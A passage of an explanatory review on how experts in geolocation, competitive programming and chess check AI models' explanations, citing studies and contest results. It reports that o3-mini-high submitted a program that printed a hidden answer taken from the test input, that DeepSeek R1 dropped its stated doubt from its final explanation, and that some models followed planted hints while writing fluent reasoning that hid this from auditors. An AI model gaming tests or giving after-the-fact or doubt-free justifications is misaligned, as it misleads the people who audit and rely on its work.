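The models' remaining fault is that they leave out small details. In one South African scene, all three players cited the wooden electricity pole and its cluster of small insulators. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised South Africa but didn't mention the pole. GPT-5 mentioned poles but described them as typical of rural Australia, and guessed a town north of Adelaide. In other scenes, the models overlooked yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama and distant snow poles in Norway.

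Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when they convert an image into a form they can process. To test this, they shrank two images before giving them to Gemma 3, and its guesses changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv and from Vermont to the Cotswolds. The test covered only two images, and Gemma still cited the power lines in the first after it was shrunk, so that changed guess is poor evidence that the small details had disappeared.

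These examples show that the mistakes happen, but not how often. Misattributions such as the "German" post most need an expert to catch them. But the players had to ignore this kind of mistake under the marking rules, so GeoRC's scores make little use of the knowledge that is hardest to find elsewhere.

### Whether models recognise the place first

Hays believes that models recognise a place implicitly, from many features at once, and then look for evidence to support the answer, which makes their explanations after-the-fact justifications. He told Georgia Tech that the invented details revealed this, because they so often fit the correct country. Gemini can't have identified Ukraine from letters that don't exist. If it had reasoned from the details it described, such errors should often have led it to the wrong country. It seems more likely that the model had already settled on Ukraine and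 supplied the letters to match.

This is a good argument, but "so often" is an impression rather than a count. Another possibility is that the model detected real signs of Ukraine, such as the houses and the concrete poles, and these led it to misread a blur as Cyrillic. Its explanation would then be partly faithful and partly invented.

One way to investigate is to alter the photograph. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *GeoCloak* while looking for ways to protect people's privacy. They had o3 list the location clues in 172 photographs of the sort people post on social media, then used an image editor to paint out the top-ranked clue in each. o3's accuracy barely changed for countries, from 97.7% to 95.6%, but fell from 28.6% to 22.1% for cities. When the editor added a misleading clue instead, country accuracy dropped to 71.4%. In one example, o3 still placed a shopping street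 in Columbus, Ohio, after the editor removed the Tiffany shopfront, but changed its guess to Florida when the editor added a plaque naming a plaza after José Martí.

Hays's theory predicts that removing a clue will have little effect, but we would expect the same result if o3 had reasoned honestly from six good clues and lost one. The ranking weakens the test further. It gave four times as much weight to a clue's small size as to its estimated relevance, so Xu and colleagues may often have removed a clue that o3 hardly needed. The result for false clues is more informative, because it shows that o3's answers depend on visible details of the kind that explanations cite, at least when a detail is striking enough.

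Visible text is one such detail. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that masking it in street scenes reduced two models' accuracy at naming the city by 22–28% and increased their median error by more than 100 km. So when a model cites a sign that is in the image, the sign may well have influenced its guess.

Other experiments look at when a model settles on its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that a model has fixed before it writes any reasoning. Researchers can test for this by deleting the reasoning, or replacing it with a misleading version, and checking whether the answer changes.

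Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, interrupted 18 models at each step of their written reasoning and measured which answer they favoured. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few, and later steps mostly reinforced it. However, models specially trained in reasoning kept getting more accurate on mathematical diagrams as they used more of their reasoning, so the text contributed to their answers. The same study planted misleading hints in the prompt. Some models followed the hint while writing fluent reasoning that appeared to be based on the picture. An auditor who saw only the text would accept that kind of explanation.

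Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found that the answer could often be read from four models' internal states before the models had finished writing. The researchers built a detector to stop the reasoning at that point. On two sets of visual questions, this cut the text by 75–79% and slightly improved accuracy. Most of the text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, though the part before the cut may have been essential.

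None of the timing experiments asked models to locate photographs, and the experiments with altered photographs did not test timing. Together they support a weaker version of Hays's view. Visible features do drive the answers, but models often settle on an answer early, and what they write afterwards can include things that played no part. Researchers could test this more directly with GeoRC's scenes. They could ask a model for the country alone, with no room to write reasons, and see whether it does just as well. They could then paint out the features it cites when it does explain its answer, one at a time and in combination.

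GeoRC's scores measure how closely a model's explanation agrees with those of experts, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that recognised Ukraine by its general look would score close to zero if its explanation accurately reported that. A model could also score highly by listing the clues experts favour, even if it had used none of them.

### Whether the experts' own explanations are complete

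The players may also justify their answers afterwards. Hays concedes in the Georgia Tech lecture that the experts' chains of reasoning might be deductions made before the decision or rationalisations made after it. He adds that an expert's first recognition is so fast that it isn't really detective work.

Casapu describes his method as top-down, starting with roads and electricity poles to find the country, then turning to vegetation, landscape and architecture. Many of the chains follow this order. But he also told Georgia Tech that writing his reasons down was a great way to find out why he guesses as he does, and that he has practised more methodically since. If he learned his reasons by writing them, he probably wasn't consulting all of them while he played. Some of what he wrote may be a reconstruction, and the exercise may have changed how he plays.

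Agreement among the players doesn't remove this doubt, because they can learn the same clues from public guides such as Plonk It, which Hays shows in his lecture. Painting out the South African pole that all three cited would be as good a test for people as for models, if the players hadn't seen the scene before.

Hays argues that the experts' chains are useful either way, because they are accurate and teach other people to do the task. That seems right for judging whether a model's reasons are true and relevant. But nobody knows how faithful the experts' chains are, so they can't serve as a standard of faithfulness.

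They are also not ground truth the way map coordinates are. The players wrote the reference chains and marked the sample that Talreja and colleagues used to choose the judge. Santanam named the wrong country in 15 of the 150 shared scenes, but his chains for those scenes are among the 800 that models have to match.

### Stated limits and newer models

The experts' lists are incomplete, so a model could in principle reach the right country for true reasons that no expert wrote down. Talreja and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely. All the chains are in English, and every model got the same prompt, though some might have done better with one written for them. The researchers also lacked the computing power to run the largest open-weight models, so the poor results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen apply only to small versions. The experts didn't mark where each clue appears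 in the image, so it is harder to tell whether a model failed to detect a pole or detected it but misjudged it.

The newest model in the table, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. Hays remarked in his lecture that the gap hadn't narrowed much over the last few generations. The table supports this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score no higher than their predecessors. But those releases span only about seven months, a short period from which to predict how later models will do.

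In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a much better later result on GeoRC, an F1 of 60.3 for their system GeoSkill, which would put it above the human experts. GeoSkill looks up written rules of thumb before it answers, and the first rules came from champion players' reasoning chains. That would help it sound like a champion even if it had not become better at explaining its answers.

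The scale also seems to have changed. Yang and colleagues give GeoCLIP, a program that matches images to coordinates and writes no explanations, a score of 48.9, higher than any model's score in the original table. Their own system scores 56.9 even without its rules, about the same as the agreement between experts. The two sets of numbers are not comparable, so the 60.3 doesn't show that the gap has closed. Talreja and colleagues have published their chains and judging code, and running the original judge on current models would be a fairer check.

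## Competitive programmers diagnose failed solutions

GeoRC could score a model's reasons only by comparing them with reasons that players had written. Competitive programmers can test a solution more directly, because a program that gives the wrong output for a permitted input is incorrect however its author explains it. Olympiad medallists have used such failures to work out where AI models' ideas go wrong.

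### How a contest judges a program

A contest problem describes a task, limits the size of the input and shows a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. The contestant submits a program, and the judging system runs it on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. Some tests are very large, so a correct but slow method can fail. The contestant gets a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", usually without seeing the test that caused it.

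Contest judging is strict. Under ICPCHK's *JudgingNotes*, written for a regional round of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a program fails if it runs too long on any one test or misspells "infinity" when the problem asks for that word.

### Hacking on Codeforces

On Codeforces, contestants can also try to break one another's programs, which the site calls hacking. Under the original rules, the site divides contestants into rooms of about 20. During the contest it runs each program on only 2 to 10 preliminary tests, which typically leave out the largest inputs and awkward special cases. A contestant who passes these tests can lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read the programs of others in the room.

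A contestant who spots a flaw in another contestant's program submits an input that should expose it, and the site runs the program on that input. If the program fails, the hacker gains 100 points and the victim loses the points for the problem. If it passes, the hacker loses 50. Victims who haven't locked the problem may repair their programs, but they can't see the input that caused the failure. When the contest ends, the site runs all remaining programs on the full tests.

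These stakes discourage careless hacks. A hack that succeeds with probability p gains 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. In a later guide, the user qwexd gives the same stakes and urges people to be certain before they try. Hackers must also have solved the problem themselves and locked their solution, so they can no longer fix mistakes in it.

Hacking works well as a form of peer audit because the input demonstrates the flaw, so the hacker doesn't have to explain it and nobody has to trust the hacker. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that the input from a successful hack joins the final tests, so it catches everyone who made the same mistake. An unsuccessful hack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the program survived one more input.

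Some users have abused the hacking system. XoXoHarsh described users who submitted a correct program from one account and a sabotaged copy from another, then hacked the copy. One sabotaged copy contained a special condition for the input "farazf". XoXoHarsh thought they were after points, but the round was in Division 3, and according to a reply in *Can someone explain how hacking in codefores work*, hacks earn no points there. Ras_Vz worried that people could lock a problem just to read and leak others' code. A commenter wanted hacking during contests abolished.

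### What the medallists found

LiveCodeBench Pro is the main study in which competitive programmers examined AI solutions in detail. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI, for school pupils) and similar contests up to April 2025. They captured the problems as they appeared, before anyone could post solutions online. Olympiad medallists and other experts labelled each problem by the techniques it required and sorted the techniques into three groups. At least one more expert checked each problem's labels.

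| Kind of problem | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-heavy | Knowing a standard technique and coding it correctly | Find the fewest digits to change in a string of 0s and 1s so that it appears inside a longer string |
| Logic-heavy | A careful derivation, step by step | Count the ways to split numbers into groups so that the groups' ranges add up to no more than a given total |
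| Observation-heavy | An insight that makes the program short and easy | Decide who wins a game in which players take numbers from a list |

In the list game, players take turns removing a number that is no smaller than the last one removed, and whoever can't move loses. The first player can win exactly when some number appears an odd number of times. A contestant who sees this only has to write a program that counts how often each number appears. Codeforces rates the problem 900, meaning a contestant with that rating has an even chance of solving it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted a wrong program.

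The models of early 2025 did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems, while most fell below a rating of 1500 on several observation-heavy types, including games. Zheng and colleagues compared ratings because the percentage of problems solved can mislead. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 75% of problems that needed "two pointers" (scanning a list with two moving markers) but only 37% of those that needed a "segment tree" (a structure for answering questions about stretches of a list). Its rating was nevertheless higher on the segment-tree problems, at 2495 against 1923, because they were much harder.

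To find out why programs failed, the experts read 125 rejected submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini, line by line, and 125 by humans of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors of algorithmic logic than the humans, where the method itself is wrong, and 25 fewer errors in implementing the logic. Only humans forgot to set a variable's starting value or got the input or output format wrong. o3-mini also submitted 45 more programs that failed the problem's sample inputs, but it could not run its code before submitting it.

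Since the experts read only failures, these numbers describe the mix of mistakes, not how often each occurs. A contestant who never makes coding slips will fail only because of bad ideas, even if another contestant has just as many bad ideas per problem. So the 34 extra errors don't show that o3-mini's ideas were worse overall than those of similarly rated humans. But they do give an auditor reason to check the method first when an o3-mini program fails.

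Reading the submissions also revealed behaviour that a verdict would have recorded as an ordinary failure. In interactive problems, a program must discover hidden information by sending questions to the judging system. For one of these, o3-mini-high wrote a program that didn't attempt the task. It checked whether the input included the hidden answer, as happens when someone is testing a hack, and printed that answer if it was there or a guess if it wasn't. The accompanying explanation openly described the trick.

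### A confident justification for a wrong program

Zheng and colleagues also printed DeepSeek R1's reasoning on an observation-heavy problem. The contestant gets a list of numbers and may repeatedly pick one, add 1 to it and move it to the end. The aim is to make the list as small as possible in dictionary order, which compares lists by their first numbers, then their second, and so on.

R1's solution was to move every number that had a smaller one somewhere to its right, and to arrange the moved numbers in ascending order at the end. R1's justification was that sorting the moved numbers gives the smallest list.

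The program fails on the list 2, 1, 5. R1's rule moves only the 2, which becomes 3, and produces 1, 5, 3. Moving the 5 as well produces 1, 3, 6, which is smaller because its second number is 3 instead of 5. R1 correctly sorts the moved numbers, but its rule for choosing which numbers to move is wrong. Its justification covers only the sorting, so a reader could agree with all of it and still miss the mistake.

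R1's earlier reasoning included a plan to "write the code that passes all the samples and hope it works", but its final explanation expressed none of that doubt. Seeing the reasoning would have given an auditor a good reason to look for a counterexample. With only the final answer, the auditor would have had to rely on expertise.

### Scores since 2025

The benchmark's original scores, from June 2025, are now out of date. At that time, o4-mini-high solved 53.5% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones (rated above 3000). Its overall rating was 2116, and by the Elo formula a contestant with that rating has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a score of zero on the hard tier was expected.

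In 2026 Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which tracks published results, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rating of 2887. Under the Elo formula, a model with that rating has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and about a 3% chance at 3500. These are predictions, not measured scores, but they show how outdated the earlier score of zero is. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, found that GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of the benchmark's problems across all difficulties, with one attempt at each.

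AI systems have also overtaken the best humans in live contests. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The fourth-placed human team solved nine and won gold.

The finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, have a heuristic division, where programs compete for the best score on an open-ended task, and an algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division, and OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in July 2026 and solved all five algorithm problems, including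 two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

A month later, a system that Ficek and colleagues built from Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system ran unofficially and without the organisers' supervision, but had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

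### Whether the diagnosis still holds

Zheng and colleagues thought that models lacked the novel insights needed for the hardest problems. That claim no longer holds in general after the AtCoder result. Sakana AI also reports that its agent beat 804 humans in an AtCoder heuristic contest, using an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem setters had intended.

Experts have found it hard to keep track of which problems are difficult for models. In early 2025, several models' contest ratings fell, and Zheng and colleagues suggested that setters might be choosing problems that exploited the models' weaknesses to thwart cheating. The AtCoder organisers picked a heuristic problem for 2026 that was supposed to favour humans, but OpenAI won by a wide margin.

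The finding about the mix of mistakes may have held up better, because bad ideas should account for more of the remaining failures as models make fewer coding slips. However, the detailed annotations cover only o3-mini, so someone would need to read failed solutions from current models to confirm this.

Zheng and colleagues found that giving o4-mini-medium ten tries instead of one raised its rating from 1793 to 2334. Three of the five problem types on which it improved most were observation-heavy, where a contestant can often guess the pattern and submit a solution to test it.

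Ficek and colleagues' method uses feedback on earlier submissions to guide later ones. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The IOI awards partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, so the scores show which parts still fail, and the model uses them in the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the IOI allows per problem. On the 2025 problems, the general version of their larger model scored 304 out of 600 from single attempts and 502 after five rounds. On the ICPC problems, where the only feedback is pass or fail, later rounds raised the average number solved only from 9.0 to 9.6.

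Human contestants may also resubmit, so comparing the model with them is fair. But someone who uses the model without a judging system gets only one attempt, and a single attempt earned about half the points on these problems. Contest results are therefore a poor guide to how far an auditor should trust a model's first answer.

### What a passed test suite leaves unchecked

The sabotaged program that XoXoHarsh found shows how little a set of tests can guarantee. If a program fails on just one of the roughly 309 million strings of six lowercase letters, a hundred random strings have about a 1 in 3 million chance of including it. A person reading the code would notice the odd condition immediately.

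Honest mistakes are usually easier to catch because they affect many inputs or cluster around special cases. Zheng and colleagues describe how Codeforces' testers, mostly from the top 1% of users, try to write flawed programs that still pass, so that the problem setters have to strengthen the tests. This process can miss mistakes that nobody thought of. The user lOthBroK286 noticed that people were still breaking accepted programs four or five days after a round had ended, and commenters replied that highly rated users are allowed to do so. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a program is correct. LiveCodeBench Pro depends on the same tests because Zheng and colleagues relied on the contest sites to judge the models' programs.

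Even a perfect test suite would check only the program. Suppose a model correctly solves the list game by counting, but explains that the first player should always begin by taking the largest number. That advice loses on the list 1, 2, 2. The first player takes a 2, the opponent takes the other 2, and the remaining 1 is too small to play. Taking the 1 first would have won. The program would still pass every test because it never uses the bad advice.

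Human contestants can also use a pattern without having to prove that it continues. In one Codeforces problem, the official solution is to calculate the results for short rows of coloured cells, notice that they eventually repeat every 34 cells, and apply the pattern to rows of up to 500,000. To check whether an explanation is right, an auditor has to test its claims separately, and a small case like 1, 2, 2 is often the quickest way.

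### Whether models can break their own programs

Some models already look for such cases. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high the problem that R1 had failed, this time with the ability to run code. The model wrote a slow program that tried every sequence of moves on short lists, and checked its faster drafts against the results. One draft used the same rule that R1 had submitted. It failed on the list 5, 2, 1, 4, so o4-mini-high abandoned it. The next draft failed on 4, 1, 1, 5, but o4-mini-high eventually reached a correct solution.

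Competitive programmers check their solutions against brute-force programs, a practice they call stress testing. Newer AI models still do this. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports on a problem that the human champion took until the 109th minute to solve. GPT submitted a correct program in 12 minutes, while Claude first wrote a brute-force program to check its answer.

Models seem to have been less reliable when they judged their programs without such a check. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, asked 12 models whether their own solutions to ICPC and IOI problems were right. It measured their judgment by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right program above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.84. o4-mini-high, the best of them at programming, scored 0.63. A version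 of GPT-4o scored highest, but at its success rate only about 16 of its 1,175 attempts would have been right, too few to put much weight on its lead.

Recognising a wrong program is easier than hacking it, which requires an input that makes it fail. Codeforces' archive would make a good test of whether a model can find such inputs. Researchers could mix programs that people had hacked with programs that survived, ask the model for breaking inputs, and deduct points for false alarms, as the site does.

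Stress testing on short lists can't show that a program is too slow for long ones. It can also miss a model's misreading of the problem. The model may build the same misreading into both the fast program and the slow one, and then their outputs will match on every test.

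## Testing chess explanations with engines and strong players

Software can check much of a chess explanation, whereas contest tests check a program but not its author's explanation. A program that implements the rules of chess can immediately confirm or refute a model's claim that a bishop attacks a knight, and an engine can estimate whether a move is good. But an explanation can be accurate in every detail and still miss the move's purpose, and it usually takes a player to notice.

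### Grandmasters watch language models play

In August 2025 Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, broadcast it. Pinhata (2025) reports in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that a model had four attempts at each turn to produce a legal move, and lost the game if all four failed. Kimi k2 lost all four of its games this way, none longer than eight moves. Judging by its written comments, it failed in some games because it tracked the pieces' positions correctly but got their legal moves wrong, and in others because it got the positions wrong.

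OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, commentated on the match and put Grok's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* quotes him comparing Grok to a club player "who has learnt theory and literally knows nothing else". Kaggle also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models in the background and used them to estimate human ratings of 1395 for Grok and 1686 for o3 (Chessdom, 2025). Carlsen ranked the two models in the same order with a similar gap, but his ratings were about 500 to 600 points lower. He had only a few bad games to go on, and Kaggle's figures depend on how it converted results between models into human ratings, so it is hard to tell which estimates were closer.

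The grandmaster Luke McShane annotated a game from the final in a magazine column, *LLM chess* (McShane, 2025). In that game, o3 gives away its queen on move 12. Four moves later, Grok captures a pawn with its queen on a square where o3's knight can attack Grok's queen and king together. Anyone can replay the game and confirm both mistakes. But nobody counted how many of the models' stated reasons were false, so the exhibition produced good examples but no error rate.

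### Splitting a commentary into claims

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that rate in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They gave six models a position and a move, and asked them to explain the move to a club-level player. Of the 325 moves, 75 came from a classic textbook, Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess*, and 50 from an annotated collection of games from the 2026 Candidates tournaments, whose winners challenge for the world titles. The other 200 came from 100 positions where a strong amateur is likely to go wrong, each used once with the engine's best move and once with the likely mistake.

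The method, ACT-Eval, has three stages. In the first, a language model (GPT-5.4) splits the commentary into single claims. Each claim must include the moves that lead up to it, since "White can take the bishop" might be true now and false two moves later. The model discards history and vague praise, and divides compound claims into sub-claims.

Second, GPT-5.4 checks each claim using more than 15 software tools. Some apply the rules of chess to list legal moves or the squares a piece attacks. Others use the engine Stockfish. In one example, a commentary claimed that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file, the column of squares the queen now stood on. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. A claim passes only if every part of it is true, so this one failed. Hebbar and colleagues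 leave out claims that no tool can settle, such as most remarks about pressure or coordination.

The third stage compares the surviving claims with points from human commentary. GPT-5.4 extracted these points from the textbook and the tournament notes, and experts reviewed them. Coverage, the share of these points that the model's commentary mentions, is available only for the 125 positions with human notes.

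One position shows why accuracy isn't enough. Black gives check by moving the queen to h4. The human notes make two points: the white king must go to g1, and Black can then win White's queen by capturing on g2 with the rook. The capture moves the rook from between the two queens, exposing White's queen, and it also gives check, so White has no time to take Black's queen first. One commentary explained all this and scored full coverage. Another correctly praised the move and described a powerful attack against an exposed king. It made no false claims, but it never mentioned the rook capture and scored zero.

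### How often the models were wrong

| Model | False sub-claims, no tools | False sub-claims, with tools | Coverage, no tools | Coverage, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
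| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – |

In the "with tools" columns, the model could consult Stockfish and the rules programs before writing. Gemini's coverage fell because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 of the 125 positions. Its coverage of the other 100 was 60.3%.

The small Qwen models often misstated where the pieces were. GPT-5.4 and Claude mostly described the current position correctly but made mistakes about the position several moves into a line. When the models had tools, the remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as claiming a threat that doesn't work.

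Without tools, the models were very poor at recognising bad moves. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, GPT-5.4 criticised 39, but only five of those were among the 41 bad ones. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about six. With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 and wrongly criticised only two good moves. This mainly shows that it can read an engine's evaluation, since the tools supply the answer.

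Software helps least with coverage. GPT-5.4 made less than half as many errors with an engine but mentioned no more of the experts' points. The models missed different points, so choosing the best commentary for each position would raise coverage to 83%, but someone would need the experts' list to know which was best.

### What players found in the automatic checks

Four players tested the checker. They had blitz (fast chess) ratings of 1800 to 2200 on Lichess, a free chess site, which makes them good club players but not masters. Each judged 50 claims, of which GPT-5.4 had rejected 35 and accepted 15. They could see engine analysis but not GPT-5.4's verdicts.

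The players agreed with GPT-5.4 83–94% of the time when it had rejected a claim, but only 14–57% of the time when it had accepted one. The sample was only fifteen claims, and the analysis counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect, which lowers the agreement on accepted claims. Even so, the checker seems to miss many errors, so the error rates in the table are probably too low. A player with limited time to audit would do better to review the claims the checker accepted than the ones it rejected.

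The tools help. On 29 claims that all four players had confidently marked wrong, the checker missed 21%, while GPT-5.4 without tools missed 48%. Errors often come from misreading the evidence. One commentary said that White could not prevent a black knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried some white replies, found that the knight could still get there, and marked the claim false, even though this result supported it. When Gemini was the checker, it looked at the pawn move that would stop the knight, found that the move badly damaged White's position, and accepted the claim. A checker has to know that players say "cannot prevent" when they mean "cannot prevent without making their position worse".

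Asking a language model for an overall mark works much worse. Hebbar and colleagues ran an earlier method of this kind, GCC-Eval, on the same commentaries. It gave a high mark for relevance to 96.9% of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half the sub-claims were false, so the errors made no difference to the mark.

Two of the players repeated the coverage comparison for 25 commentaries. Their scores correlated with the checker's at 0.73 and 0.75, and with each other's at 0.84. The checker was stricter, finding 33% of the points, while the players found 41% and 47%. It is therefore better for ranking models than for measuring how much any one of them covers.

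### Whether an explanation points to its move

An engine can't establish that an explanation had anything to do with the choice of move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, looked for indirect evidence of a connection using 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it. Parfenova then deleted the move notation and other direct references to the move, and asked a model to identify the move from the position and the remaining text. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to tell which move it supports.

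GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own move from 38–40% of its explanations, depending on their style, but named the puzzle's correct solution for only 6–9%. The first figure may overstate how much the explanations helped, because GPT-4.1-mini might have chosen the same move again without them. Parfenova checked for this with two other models on 50 of the puzzles.

| What the reading model received | Llama 3.3 70B named the explained move | Qwen3-32B named the explained move |
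|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, moves deleted | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The gains in the second row are within the margin of error. For these readers, nearly all the useful information was in the notation rather than the surrounding prose. But both readers are weak at chess and often failed to name any usable move, so they may have missed hints that a person would catch. Having club players read the same censored explanations would test the prose more fairly.

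Parfenova also measured how explanations affect a model that reads them. Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability to every legal move in 50 puzzles, first from the position alone and then with an explanation that GPT-4.1-mini had written for a different puzzle. With short explanations, the share of puzzles where the correct move was among Qwen's top three fell from 42% to 26%. With step-by-step calculations it fell from 40% to 22%. With explanations in a teaching style it fell from 36% to 30%, which could be chance. Explanations written for the same puzzle, with the moves deleted, didn't reliably help or hurt.

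A player would see immediately that an explanation borrowed from another position doesn't fit the board, but couldn't tell from reading it that it still leads a model away from the right move. This effect matters wherever one model's analysis becomes another's input. The experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Qwen was reading GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and the results don't show what led GPT-4.1-mini to its own moves. Swapping the text partway through a model's own reasoning would test faithfulness more directly.

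Familiar chess terms can also mislead a reader. In rook endings, when GPT-4.1-mini's explanation used the expected vocabulary, its move was easier to recover (52% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise) but less often correct (9%, compared with 14%). GPT-4.1-mini is an old, weak model that found the solution in only 8% of its attempts, so these results may not hold for models that play well.

### A model built to play and explain

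QUEEN, a model from Princeton, plays chess well. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe building it by connecting a position-evaluating network from the engine Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. They first trained the connection on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on the g-file. Then they fine-tuned the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

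QUEEN then learned mostly from its own analysis, over seven rounds. For a given position, it proposed three moves and analysed the position after each. Another language model combined the three analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish screened out explanations whose main line had got worse, and QUEEN trained on the rest. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

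On the same test, the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol reached ratings of 2201 and 2071, both well below the median of 2470 for FIDE Masters, a title two ranks below grandmaster. By the Elo formula, Gemini should score about 4.5 points in 100 games against the median grandmaster. Each model played only 32 games, so either rating could easily be off by 100 points, and newer models may be stronger.

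Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) rightly emphasised how much QUEEN owes to Leela, whose network has a rating of 2987. But Bhaskar and colleagues got the 514 by removing the network from an early version of QUEEN, before the seven rounds of training, so it should be compared with that version's original rating of 1782. Their calculation also gives 514 to any model that loses all 32 games.

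Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the prose, telling it to "act as a chess grandmaster" and mark each explanation from 1 to 5. It received Stockfish's best lines, which should help it mark the moves. For ideas such as forks and strong squares, it had to rely more on its own understanding, and telling it to act as a grandmaster doesn't make it better at chess. It also marked its own explanations and gave them the highest score for concepts, 3.61, compared with 2.76 for QUEEN's. Hebbar and colleagues guarded against this kind of bias by repeating their comparison with a second judge, but Bhaskar and colleagues report no such check, and no marks from human players.

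A human reader can quickly find things to object to. In the sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with "the bishop pair", which normally means an advantage over an opponent who has lost a bishop, and White still has both. A beginner could catch the first mistake and a club player the second, though QUEEN's recommended move may well be excellent.

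Bhaskar and colleagues also considered whether QUEEN just copies Leela's choice and attaches a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN differed from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it isn't simply copying. Its explanations may still be unfaithful, because it learned from explanations written for moves that had already been chosen by numerical score. The combining model that wrote these training examples had to recommend the move with the best score, even if the analyses made another sound better.

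### Ideas that are new to the experts

All these checks rely on chess ideas that people already have. A system far stronger than any human may choose a move for a reason that no commentary contains, and ACT-Eval would give that reason no credit for coverage. Bhaskar and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for ideas new to people inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes how Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted patterns from the program's internal activity and kept those that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

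Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's continuations in those positions, and tried new positions built on the same patterns. All four found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often than before. They had no verbal explanation, so they had to work out the idea from the moves.

The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging for audits of stronger systems. It suggests that experts can learn an unfamiliar idea well enough to apply it, which puts them in a better position to notice when a model misuses it. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study also treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer. The grandmasters learned to anticipate a program that was nearly always right, which is easier than catching one that is sometimes wrong.

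## Go players and quiz writers search for failures

While the four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's good moves, other people have searched for inputs that make AI systems fail, as Codeforces hackers do with one another's programs. In Go, such a search found a flaw that lets an amateur beat programs that normally defeat the best professionals.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones of the same colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

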